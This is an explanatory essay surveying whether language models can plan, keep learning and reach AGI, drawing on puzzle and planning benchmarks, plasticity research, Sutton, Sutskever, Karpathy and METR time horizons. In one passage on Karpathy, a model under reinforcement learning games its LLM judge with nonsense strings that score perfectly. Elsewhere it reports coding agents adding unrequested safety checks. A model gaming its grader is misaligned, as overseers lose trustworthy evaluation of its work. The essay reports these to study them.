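In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a Spanish team (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) then repeated two of the experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so that no single answer was long, but the model still began to have trouble at about eight disks. Two copies taking turns did even worse, often moving disks back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule. In River Crossing, however, the size of a puzzle was evidently a poor guide to its difficulty. The model easily took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but struggled most with four or five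 pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work.

Much of Apple's finding still stands. The reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long, exact procedure by hand, even when given the instructions, though a patient person with eight disks on a table could. The case for a fundamental barrier is much weaker, because most of the Hanoi failures look like slips in execution. That explanation doesn't fit the models' failure at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. But this failure may have been a weakness of those particular models, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with two-seat boats, the kind Apple used for three pairs.

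### A million moves without a mistake

In November 2025 a team largely from the technology company Cognizant solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes how they did this with GPT-4.1 mini, a small, non-reasoning model. Software split the puzzle into single moves. For each move, it made a fresh call to the model that included only the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. It repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, and threw out any answer that was too long or in the wrong format.

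If each vote is right with probability p, and the winner needs a lead of k votes over one rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and the winning answer must lead by three votes, the vote picks a wrong answer about once in a billion steps, so a run of a million steps succeeds about 99.9% of the time. Without voting, the run would almost certainly fail. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step.

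The calculation assumes that different calls seldom make the same mistake. This was mostly true here, though one move took 18 rounds of voting. The experiment shows that a component with a fixed error rate can be part of a system that almost never fails, as has long been true of computer memory. LeCun might call the voting software a major redesign, but the model inside it still writes one token at a time. The experiment does not show that the model can plan, because people supplied the strategy and decided how to split up the work.

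### From following a procedure to making a plan

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. LeCun said in the 2024 interview that language models could not do this deliberately. One of his reasons was that a model spends the same computation on every token, however difficult the question. That is roughly true, but a reasoning model can spend more computation on a harder problem by writing more tokens.

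For several years the test results supported him. The usual test was PlanBench, a collection of planning problems. Some versions of the problems scramble the names so that a model cannot rely on the meaning of words such as "stack". Early language models did badly on PlanBench, although its Blocks World problems have at most five blocks and take at most 16 moves.

Recent models do much better. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of the problems in four PlanBench sets without help, while GPT-5 mini averaged 76.6%, with large differences between sets. The newer GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than with a team of agents built around PDDL, the formal language that planning programs use. With those agents, it solved every problem in three sets and over 90% in the fourth.

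*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, updated 2026) compared language models with the best specialist programs on a much harder test. The researchers wrote 360 new problems in eight areas from an international planning competition. Some problems had hundreds of blocks and needed more than 1,000 moves. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The researchers also ran the problems with all names replaced by random strings, which makes no difference to a planning program.

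| System | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (competition-winning planner) | 234 | 234 |

The scores with random names are better evidence of planning, because a model that only recalled familiar wording should do badly there. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized some puzzles from their structure alone, so it may have drawn on solutions in its training data. But it never recognized four of the eight areas, and in those it solved only seven fewer puzzles in total when the names changed.

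The length of the plans is also evidence against the simple error formula. GPT-5 produced a valid 1,729-step plan for an elevator problem, which would have been nearly impossible if every token had carried a 0.1% risk of a fatal error.

It is therefore still fair to say that GPT-3.5 cannot plan, and almost fair to say the same of GPT-4.1. The best reasoning models can plan when the problem lists every possible action and any valid plan will do, but they still fail often. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed almost a third of the problems, and solved only 15 of 45 in Sokoban, a warehouse puzzle in which a box pushed into a corner is stuck for good. Scorpion Maidu, a specialist planning program, solved 22. Specialist programs are also still far better at finding the shortest plan.

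LeCun could class these problems as symbol manipulation, which he already treats as an exception, and they do leave out the uncertainty of a real kitchen or building site. But in 2024 he expected systems able to plan their answers to have a blueprint "extremely different" from that of autoregressive models, whereas GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still generate text token by token, as autoregressive models do.

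His claim in the same interview that searching by generating many candidate texts is "horribly inefficient" has held up better. Corrêa and colleagues found that the specialist planners typically needed seconds on a single processor core, while the language models used orders of magnitude more energy. On the problems with random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

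## Does AGI need machines that keep learning from experience?

The planning tests gave each model a complete list of the permitted actions and their effects. New employees get no such list and have to learn how an office works by working there. Sutton thinks intelligence is mostly this kind of learning, and that language models cannot do it.

Sutton argued to Patel in September 2025 that a language model learns from examples of the form "here's a situation, and here's what a person did", and that nothing in those examples shows whether the person did the right thing. In reinforcement learning, he said, the right action is the one that brings reward, so a system can check its beliefs against what happens. Sutton follows the computer scientist John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Patel suggested that a language model's goal is to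 predict the next token. Sutton replied that this does not count as a goal, because predicting tokens doesn't influence them.

He also said that nothing surprises a language model. It can predict how a person will reply, but it does not change if the person replies differently. But when the model in Apple's robot experiment detected that its cameras were miscalibrated, its response looked a lot like surprise. Its weights stayed the same, however, so without a saved note it would have to detect the problem again in its next session.

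The complaint about goals applies more to pretraining than to the reinforcement learning that follows it. When Patel brought up mathematics, Sutton conceded that a system looking for a proof has a goal. But he compared mathematics to ordinary planning, because its rules are known, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world. Like LeCun, he makes an exception for mathematics. Coding agents are harder to reconcile with his view, because an agent that runs a program and reads the error message is, on a small scale, acting and seeing what happens.

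The remaining objection is that a model stops learning when its developer releases it. By August 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed had co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. In a Sequoia Capital podcast that month, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said that language models' "weights never change", and found it odd that anyone could claim PhD-level expertise for "something that doesn't learn at all anymore". He called language models an amazing breakthrough but put skill with language at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence", which can only be a guess.

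### The bitter lesson

Sutton is best known outside his field for "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay about the history of AI. He argues that researchers kept building their own knowledge into programs. This helped for a while, but general methods that improve with more computation, mainly search and learning, then overtook those programs. One example is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned board games without human knowledge and played better than its predecessor, AlphaGo.

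People often cite Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" as an argument for larger language models. Sutton thinks these models confirm the lesson in one way, because predicting the next token is a simple method that can use enormous amounts of computation, but also violate it, because their ability comes from human writing, of which the internet holds a finite amount. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them eventually.

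Patel asked why developers could not start with a language model and add learning from experience. Sutton saw no reason in principle why they couldn't, but said that in practice starting with human knowledge "has always turned out to be bad", perhaps because people become attached to it. But he also called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" that need not hold for the next 70 years. AlphaZero's games suit learning without human knowledge, because a computer can play any number of them against itself by known rules. Karpathy's early web agent, by contrast, started with no human knowledge and learned nothing.

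### A world too big to learn in advance

Sutton and Javed's deeper reason for continual learning is what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents. Even two equally large minds could not model each other completely. An agent's knowledge must therefore be approximate, and the agent does best if it keeps adjusting that knowledge to the part of the world it is in. Sutton told Patel that people become useful at work by learning what their own colleagues and clients like, rather than what the average person likes, and that no developer can build all of this into an AI system beforehand.

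For the same reason, Sutton calls synthetic data, which programs generate for training, "just a big mistake". Javed gave the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. Experts would have to understand the problem before they could generate good data for it, while the drone could learn by flying. Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, pointed out that newer self-driving car companies train largely in simulation, with good results. Javed answered that engineers have to keep correcting the simulator whenever it differs from the road. He would rather have the agent build its own simulator and correct it from experience. This position is milder than Sutton's because it accepts simulated experience and objects only to making people maintain the simulator.

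Sutton also said that nobody has a system that learns a model of the world and then plans with it. V-JEPA 2's robot arm does both on a small scale. Javed quickly narrowed Sutton's claim to models built from abstractions the system discovers for itself.

### Context, notes and retraining

If the world is too big to learn in advance, an agent has to adapt to its surroundings, but its weights may not have to change. A language model also adapts to whatever is in its context window, and it takes in far more from each token there than from each token of its training text. Patel calculated that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits in its weights for every token of pretraining text and 320 kilobytes in working memory for every token in the window, a 35-million-fold difference.

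Karpathy thinks a network may run something like gradient descent, the method that adjusts its weights in training, while it reads. He recalled a study in which a network was given a series of points on a line and had to predict the next one. Its internal calculations resembled gradient descent, although its weights didn't change. If that happens in large models too, a network with fixed weights can contain a learning procedure.

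The context window eventually fills up, so many assistants also save notes about their users and reread them later. Javed accepts that notes can hold some knowledge but says that the weights must change as well. He described people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they learn to do it by watching their feet. A written reminder to watch their feet would not teach them this. But much of what a new employee learns can be written down, such as who approves invoices or which format a client prefers, and a manager can check and correct a note more easily than a change to billions of weights.

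Developers can also collect data from use and train the model again. Javed cited Cursor, a code editor whose autocomplete model learns from its users this way. He agreed that this counts as continual learning but complained that it is inefficient. Cursor pools data from many users, so none of them can teach their own copy something specific. Pooling also lets every copy benefit from what the others have learned, which Sutton values. He told Patel that sharing knowledge among copies would save each machine from starting from scratch as a child does.

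### Forgetting the old and failing to learn the new

Two problems keep developers from leaving training switched on. In catastrophic forgetting, learning something new changes weights that older skills depend on, which makes those skills worse. In loss of plasticity, a network that has trained for a long time becomes worse at learning anything new.

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, gave the best-known demonstration of lost plasticity. Sutton was a coauthor. The team used ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, to make thousands of small tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. A network classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly in the early tasks. The tasks did not get harder, but by the 2,000th the network did little better than a linear network, which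 has no hidden layers, and sometimes did worse.

In another test, the team gave a network five new categories of picture at a time while it continued to practice the old ones. After learning 100 categories, it was 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch on all of them. The worst result came from a simulated ant that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. It improved for about 3 million training steps, but then its performance collapsed, and by 20 million steps it was failing every time, although the floor had not changed.

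Inside these networks, Dohare and colleagues found that many units had gone dormant or become copies of one another. A new network has random weights, which give it a variety of units to build on, and long training uses this variety up. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing it. Ordinary backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to an error, so that gradient descent can correct it. The new algorithm does the same and then adds these steps after each update:

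1. It updates a usefulness score u for every hidden unit, using the formula u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|. Here h is the unit's output and Σ|w| is the total size of the weights on its outgoing connections. A unit that is usually silent, or that other units barely listen to, gets a low score.
2. It exempts recently created units, which have not had time to become useful.
3. It adds a tiny fraction of the number of remaining units to a counter. When the counter passes one, it selects the unit with the lowest score.
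4. It gives that unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the fresh unit does not disturb what the network already does. Ordinary training then finds a use for it, or it eventually becomes a candidate for replacement again.

In the test with 100 categories, continual backpropagation replaced one in 100,000 units at each update. In the last layer, which had 512 units, that meant replacing one unit about every 200 updates. This was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity. The algorithm also did best on the ImageNet tasks. When the team combined it with a slight pull on the weights toward zero, the ant kept improving for all 50 million steps.

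That pull, known as L2 regularization, often helped on its own, and on ImageNet it kept a network improving for at least 5,000 tasks. Dohare and colleagues concluded that loss of plasticity is not inherent in neural networks. Their paper is rather weak evidence for abandoning language models, since the fix is a small addition to standard training.

The paper also does not address forgetting. The team kept training the network with 100 categories on its old pictures to isolate plasticity. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that forgetting is also "totally curable". He proposes giving every weight its own step size, the amount by which it can move in one update. Most weights would hardly move, so a new example could not destroy what they store. The network would have to learn these step sizes along with everything else, and Javed said this would mean training a new model from scratch. They hope to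 do it in the next couple of years.

### Tests in larger networks

Continual backpropagation has done less well in tests by other researchers. In *Vision Transformers that Never Stop Learning*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried it on a transformer that classifies pictures. Across 200 tasks, the network's average accuracy was 14.9% lower than when it started fresh on each task. Five settings of continual backpropagation brought only marginal gains, while a method that controls the size of each update helped much more. The team had applied continual backpropagation only to the feed-forward layers, so it could not repair any damage in the attention layers.

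On simulated robot tasks, the approach tested in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) generally failed to beat the method it was meant to improve. The problem seemed to be keeping old skills more than learning new ones.

The most relevant test for language models comes from the AI company Zyphra, in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026). Hernandez-Garcia had also worked on the *Nature* paper. The team trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. The models learned from English, Chinese, French and five other languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, the team trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how fast its errors fell. Experience with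 other languages helped most of the models at first, but eventually every model became worse at learning Vietnamese.

Larger models lasted longer. The team fitted the formula

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. For a billion parameters this gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, and for 7 billion parameters about 9 trillion tokens. Because the exponent is below one, doubling a model's size less than doubles the time it has.

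Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that scale alone cannot prevent the problem. Their formula also suggests that the problem may be a long way off for the biggest models. In a model with a trillion parameters, it would appear after about 540 trillion tokens, 18 times the 30 trillion that LeCun quotes for the largest training runs. This estimate is very rough, because such a model would be some 3,000 times larger than any they tested. They did not try continual backpropagation on their models.

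*CLaaS* (2026) cites earlier evidence that larger language models forget more. Together with the robot result, this suggests that forgetting is the more urgent problem for anyone who wants to keep training a large model.

Sudden changes may also make plasticity loss look worse than it would be in ordinary use. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026), who work at Sutton's university, found much less plasticity loss when they blended each task gradually into the next. They point out that the world often changes this way, as when "sick" came to mean "cool". But the Zyphra team found some loss even when they mixed all eight languages from start to finish. And some changes are abrupt, such as when an agent moves to a new employer.

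Some evidence suggests that memory in the context window helps here too. In *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025), an ordinary network rapidly lost plasticity on a small, slowly changing prediction problem, but a transformer that received stored past examples along with each new one did not.

### Moving a lesson from the context into the weights

Researchers made practical progress on forgetting in 2026. Developers usually teach a model a new skill by training it to reproduce experts' answers, which can pull it far from its previous behavior. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, had the model teach itself instead. One copy, the teacher, sees a question together with an expert's answer. Another copy, the student, sees only the question and writes its own answer. Training then reduces the difference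 between the two copies' token probabilities:

D( π(y | x) ‖ π(y | x, c) )

Here x is the question, c is the expert's answer and y is the student's answer. π gives the probability of an answer, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The student learns to answer as if it could see the expert's answer. Since the teacher is nearly the same model, the student does not have to change much. On a test of choosing the right software tool, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 42% of the problems unaided and all of them when it could see the expert's answer. Measured by D, the teacher was about half as far from the original model as a model trained in the usual way.

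The team then trained one model on chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning, one after another. It learned each skill and kept the earlier ones. With the usual method, performance on each skill fell as soon as training on the next began.

Three skills are far fewer than a career requires, and all the lessons came from experts, so the method still depends on the human knowledge that Sutton wants agents to do without. *CLaaS* comes closer to his idea. It describes a system that updates a model during use based on how its answers turned out, and retrains it on past experiences to limit forgetting. If methods like these work on a larger scale, Sutton will have been right that agents need to keep learning, but wrong that a language model is a bad place to start.

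### Ghosts and zebras

Sutton treats animals as the ideal learners. He told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence, and that language is a thin veneer on top. In his account, babies learn by waving their hands and seeing what happens, without anyone showing them which muscles to twitch.

In reply, Karpathy told Patel that a zebra runs after its mother within minutes of being born, so it cannot have learned to run by trial and error. Evolution built the skill in. Developers cannot rerun evolution, but they can train a network to imitate documents from the internet, which also builds in a lot of knowledge and ability. Karpathy therefore calls pretraining "crappy evolution." He calls the resulting models ghosts because they are purely digital and mimic people, and he thinks developers can and should make them more like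 animals over time.

Patel pointed out a weakness in the analogy. Human DNA holds about three gigabytes of information, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must pass on mainly a way of learning rather than knowledge. Karpathy largely agreed, but said that pretraining also passes on a way of learning, since it teaches a network to learn from its context. He suspects that the facts a network picks up along the way hinder it, and would like to remove many of them to leave a "cognitive core" of problem-solving methods. He is closer to Sutton here than his reply first suggests, since he too thinks that agents do badly outside what the internet covers.

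Patel and Sutton still disagree about how much imitation matters. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but called it a small addition to trial and error. But AGI, as most people in this debate define it, has to do the things that people do and other animals do not, and people learn most of those from one another. Sutton may still be right about life as a whole.

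### Sutskever's two students

Sutskever's doubt is about how well models apply what they have learned. In *Ilya Sutskever*, his November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He asked Patel to imagine two students. One practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the 100-hour student would probably have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the 10,000-hour student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem ever set and then generate more.

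He used this to explain why models pass hard tests and then make silly mistakes. A coding model might introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second. He suspects that developers choose reinforcement learning tasks with the benchmarks in mind, so scores rise faster than general ability.

Karpathy credits evolution for people's ability to learn from few examples. Sutskever accepted this explanation for sight and movement. But he argued that mathematics and programming are too recent for people to have evolved a talent for them, and people still learn them reliably from few examples. He concluded that people "might just have better machine learning, period". This is a good argument against inborn knowledge of programming, but a weaker one against the possibility that evolution supplied more general abilities that programmers now use. The 100-hour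 student had also spent some 20 years learning about the world before those hours began. When Patel asked what corresponds to that earlier preparation, Sutskever said only that such students have the "it" factor.

Sutskever thinks it would help to have a better value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the result is known. A chess player who loses a piece does not have to finish the game to know that something went wrong. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning for language models, the system gets no signal until it has produced a whole answer, perhaps after thousands of steps. Sutton, who helped invent a technique for learning from changes in such an estimate, makes the same point about long projects. Sutskever wonders whether emotions play this role in people. He recalled a man who stopped feeling emotion after brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but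 took hours to choose his socks.

But he also said that a value function only makes learning faster, so it cannot be the only thing missing. He has ideas about the rest but declined to share them, because companies no longer discuss such things freely. Outsiders therefore cannot check the central part of his case.

Sutskever does not expect scale to fill the gap. He describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and says researchers now have to look for new ideas again, with much bigger computers. He told Patel that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but would not transform everything, and he expected present methods to "go some distance and then peter out". The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that he softened this on X a few days later, writing that scaling would keep bringing improvements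 and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. Better scores alone cannot refute this softer claim. A fairer test would be to compare how much practice a model and a person need to learn a job that is new to both.

Sutskever's forecast of 5 to 20 years is for a system that learns as well as a human and then becomes superhuman. He gave no calculation to support it. He takes people as proof that such learning is possible, but he also said that a human neuron may do more computation than researchers think, which could make such a system harder to build.

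## Why did Karpathy say agents would take a decade, and what happened next?

Karpathy gave his estimate of a decade in response to people in the industry who had called 2025 the year of agents. He told Patel that he used coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex every day and found them impressive, but that nobody would hire one as an employee or an intern. He said they had poor memories, used computers clumsily, and handled too few kinds of material other than text. When Patel asked why fixing all this would take ten years rather than one or fifty, Karpathy offered only his intuition that on average "it just feels like a decade".

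The interview's title applies the ten-year estimate to AGI, and Karpathy later did the same on X. He uses OpenAI's original definition of AGI, a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. He said people now usually leave out physical work, which he called a major concession, and guessed that only 10% to 20% of the economy is work someone could do from home. An agent that could replace any office worker would therefore meet his standard for agents but not his definition of AGI. Roytburg reported that Karpathy called his timelines five to ten times more pessimistic than many public predictions.

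### The march of nines

Much of Karpathy's intuition came from self-driving cars, which he worked on at Tesla from 2017 to 2022. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself in 1986. In about 2014, a friend at Waymo took him around Palo Alto in a car that drove perfectly, and he thought the problem was nearly solved. In 2025 he told Patel that self-driving was still nowhere near done.

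Karpathy explained the delay as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, a system that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. Each nine takes about as much work as the last, even though it removes far fewer failures, because the remaining failures are rare and unlike one another, and engineers have to track them down in small groups. He estimated that his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in five years.

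Extra nines are worth the effort only where mistakes do serious harm. Karpathy thinks that is true of serious software, where one bug can expose the personal data of millions of people. Patel doubted that cars were a good guide, because engineers had spent much of those years teaching cars to recognize what was in front of them, whereas language models already come with some common sense. He added that running another copy of a model is much cheaper than building another car. Karpathy agreed about the cost and said that working with bits is "a million times easier" than working with anything physical. He was less sure about the common sense, because the models still had many gaps.

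Software also differs from driving because a programmer can test an agent's work before anyone relies on it, and can usually undo it afterward. An agent that gets one program in ten wrong is still useful if tests catch the bad one, whereas a car that goes wrong on one trip in ten is useless. Coding agents could therefore become valuable with several fewer nines of reliability than cars needed, though only where tests can detect the mistakes.

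### One reward for a thousand steps

Karpathy also thought that the main method for improving agents was bad. Reinforcement learning is "terrible", he told Patel, and it just happens that everything before it was worse. He gave the example of a model that makes a hundred attempts at a math problem, of which three reach the right answer. In a simple version of the method, the training program gives each attempt the weight

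A = r − r̄

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and r̄ is the average over all the attempts, here 0.03. Training makes every token in a successful attempt more likely, with a weight of 0.97, and every token in a failed attempt slightly less likely, with a weight of −0.03. A successful attempt may include two wrong turns before the model finds the solution, and those wrong turns get the same 0.97 as the step that solved the problem. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long piece of work produces a single number to learn from. A person would go back over the solution and decide which parts had been good.

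Developers could address this by grading each step, but they have no simple way to automate partial credit, so they use a second language model as a judge. A model trained against a judge for long enough learns to fool it. Karpathy recalled a training run in which the scores suddenly became perfect. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". The judge had not been trained on such strings and gave the solutions full marks. Developers can train the judge to reject that string, but there will always be others that fool it.

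A model also can't simply write down its reflections and train on them. Each reflection looks reasonable, Karpathy said, but ten of them on the same book chapter are nearly identical, just as ChatGPT has about three jokes. A model that trains on too much of its own output gets worse. He thinks people do something better during sleep, when the brain moves the day's events from working memory into a longer-lasting form. He guessed that language models needed another three to five major changes in how they learn.

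His criticism shows that reinforcement learning is wasteful, not that it cannot work. A wrong turn in a successful attempt also appears in many failed ones, so with enough attempts its effect should average out. This takes a lot of computation and a reliable way to check answers. Karpathy soon made the point about checking answers himself. In a November 2025 post that Willison reproduced, he wrote that a neural network can learn a task very well if it can restart the task, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic reward. Programming meets these conditions whenever a program comes with tests. In December he described reinforcement learning with checkable rewards as the major new training stage of 2025.

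### The program that agents could not write

Karpathy's most recent evidence came from nanochat, a small, complete system for building a chatbot like ChatGPT in about 8,000 lines of code. He had released it days before the interview appeared. He had tried coding agents on it and found that they didn't help overall.

One problem arose in the code that splits nanochat's training among eight chips, which have to share their corrections to the weights. Most programmers use a standard component for this, but Karpathy had written his own shorter routine, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard component. They also added safety checks he did not need and used outdated functions. He told Patel that they had too much memory of how people usually write such code. For most of the work he preferred autocomplete, where he typed the first few letters in the right place and the model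 finished the line.

Agents helped Karpathy with a routine report. They also helped him rewrite one component in Rust, a programming language he knew less well, because he had a working Python version and tests to compare the two. But he said models were not very good at code that nobody had written before. He said this was part of why his timelines were longer, since AI researchers mostly write that kind of code.

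Karpathy was describing his experience with one deliberately unusual program, using the tools available that autumn. His experience was good evidence of how well those tools worked, but gave him little basis for predicting how fast they would improve.

### What changed in December

Agents improved within weeks of Karpathy's prediction. On December 26, 2025, he wrote on X that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". He thought he could be ten times more powerful if he learned to combine the tools of the past year, and blamed his failure to do so on a lack of skill, according to the text in Ramblings of Software Craftsman's *Karpathy* (2026). Business Today (2025) reported that he compared the tools to alien technology that had arrived without a manual.

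Karpathy gave more detail in an early 2026 post, covered in The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. In November he had written about 80% of his code by hand and left 20% to agents, and in December those shares were reversed. He called this the biggest change in his work in about two decades of programming, and thought that Claude and Codex had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence".

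The same post listed many faults in the models. They made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, and they did not ask for clarification or object when they should have. They might write 1,000 lines where 100 would do, then shorten the code as soon as he complained. He advised anyone working on code that mattered to watch the models "like a hawk". He had made the same complaint about bloated code when discussing nanochat, but agents could now work sensibly on a task for longer.

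In February 2026, Willison quoted Karpathy as writing that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". By this account, he had described agents accurately in October but underestimated how quickly they would improve, at least in programming.

By March, Karpathy had almost stopped writing code himself. He said on the *No Priors* podcast that he had probably not typed a line since December, Fortune (2026) reported. In a transcript on the site Versolexis, he describes running several agents at once, one doing research, another writing code and a third planning a new feature. While he waited for one to finish, he felt he should be starting another, which he found stressful.

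He had also gone back to using agents on nanochat. His new system, autoresearch, had an agent run hundreds of experiments to find better ways to train nanochat. According to Willison, Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used a variant of the system on Liquid, which Shopify uses to generate web pages. After about 120 automated experiments, Liquid ran 53% faster. This only partly answers Karpathy's original complaint, because searching for improvements that a program can measure is easier to automate than designing an unusual piece of software, and because Liquid had 974 tests to catch mistakes.

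In May 2026 Karpathy joined Anthropic's pretraining team, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). He wrote that the next few years at the frontier of language models would be "especially formative" (Fortune, 2026). Seven months earlier he had told Patel that he could help at a frontier lab but would not make a unique difference there, and that he preferred to work on education. Because Anthropic sells coding agents, his enthusiasm in the winter, when he was independent, is better evidence than what he has written since joining.

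Karpathy's post of October 2026 groups people by their experience with AI. About 6 billion have barely used a language model, and another 1 to 2 billion occasionally use a free chatbot. About 20 million use the best available models for serious technical work and have seen agents complete complex projects from a single request. According to InternetUA's *Лише п'ять тисяч людей у світі знають справжню силу ШІ* (2026), he estimates that only about 5,000 people have access to the strongest systems inside the laboratories, where thousands of agents can work together for weeks on one piece of software. He added that less than a year earlier he was still typing code by hand.

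These are rough guesses, and outsiders cannot check what the 5,000 have seen. Karpathy gave reasons why everyone else might miss the progress, summarized in 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026). People cannot tell a good model from a much better one through small everyday requests. Models' abilities are also very uneven, and laboratories put most effort into work that pays, such as programming.

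Karpathy does not withdraw the ten-year estimate or give a new date for AGI in any of these later statements. 凤凰网, which retells his year from the interview to the October post, mentions no withdrawal either. He has clearly changed his mind about coding agents, but he has not said publicly how that affects the rest of his forecast.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

Karpathy's impressions can be compared with measurements by METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. METR collects software tasks and times skilled people doing them, or estimates the time. It then runs an agent on each task several times and fits a curve to the results, because success generally becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The curve can be written as

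P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and k describes how steeply its success falls. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve passes through 80%.

In her March 2026 essay *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. In January 2026, the record was about five hours, held by Claude Opus 4.5, and she predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, which had come out only two and a half months later. Cotra then raised her year-end prediction to more than 100 hours.

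The 12-hour figure is a rough estimate. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the lower end is barely above the estimate for the older model. METR had few long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take a person. The individual results are easier to interpret, and they show the gap between occasional and reliable success that Karpathy was describing when he talked about nines. Of 19 tasks that should take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once but only four reliably.

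The table uses the curve to give rough estimates of how long a task could be at each success rate, and when an agent would reach that rate on tasks that take a person eight hours. It assumes that k is 1, that the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026, and that the horizon doubles every seven months, about the pace of 2019 to 2025.

| Success rate | Longest task, February 2026 | 50% horizon needed for an 8-hour task | When an agent would have it |
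|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 8 hours | Already in February 2026 |
| 80% | 3 hours | 32 hours | End of 2026 |
| 90% | 80 minutes | 72 hours | Summer 2027 |
| 99% | 7 minutes | 792 hours | Summer 2029 |
| 99.9% | 43 seconds | 7,992 hours | Summer 2031 |

Each extra nine of reliability takes about two years, so the march of nines is compatible with rapidly growing time horizons. An agent that completes day-long tasks half the time could still be years away from completing them almost every time. But even the last date in the table is four years earlier than Karpathy's 2035, and few employers expect a person to get 999 out of 1,000 day-long tasks right.

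These dates are illustrative. METR has far too few long tasks to measure a 99% success rate. If success fell less steeply with task length, the later dates would be later still, while faster progress would make the dates earlier. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the estimated horizon doubled about every two months, and at that pace an agent would reach the bottom row before the end of 2027. The confidence interval is too wide to tell which pace is right.

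Cotra also doubts that time horizons mean much beyond a few weeks. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, but a project that takes months usually consists of smaller jobs. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers and assign work to others. She expects this to work for many projects but not all, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Karpathy's October post describes teams of agents organized in this way.

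### What share of paid work can agents do?

When Patel suggested charting progress by time horizons, Karpathy preferred to use OpenAI's definition and ask what share of jobs or tasks AI could take over. The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring this than time horizons do. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI introduced it in October 2025, the same month as the interview. Agents attempt complete freelance projects, and people judge whether a client would have accepted the results. The best agent scored 2.5%. This supports Karpathy's description of the agents available then, but the score predates the improvement he noticed in December.

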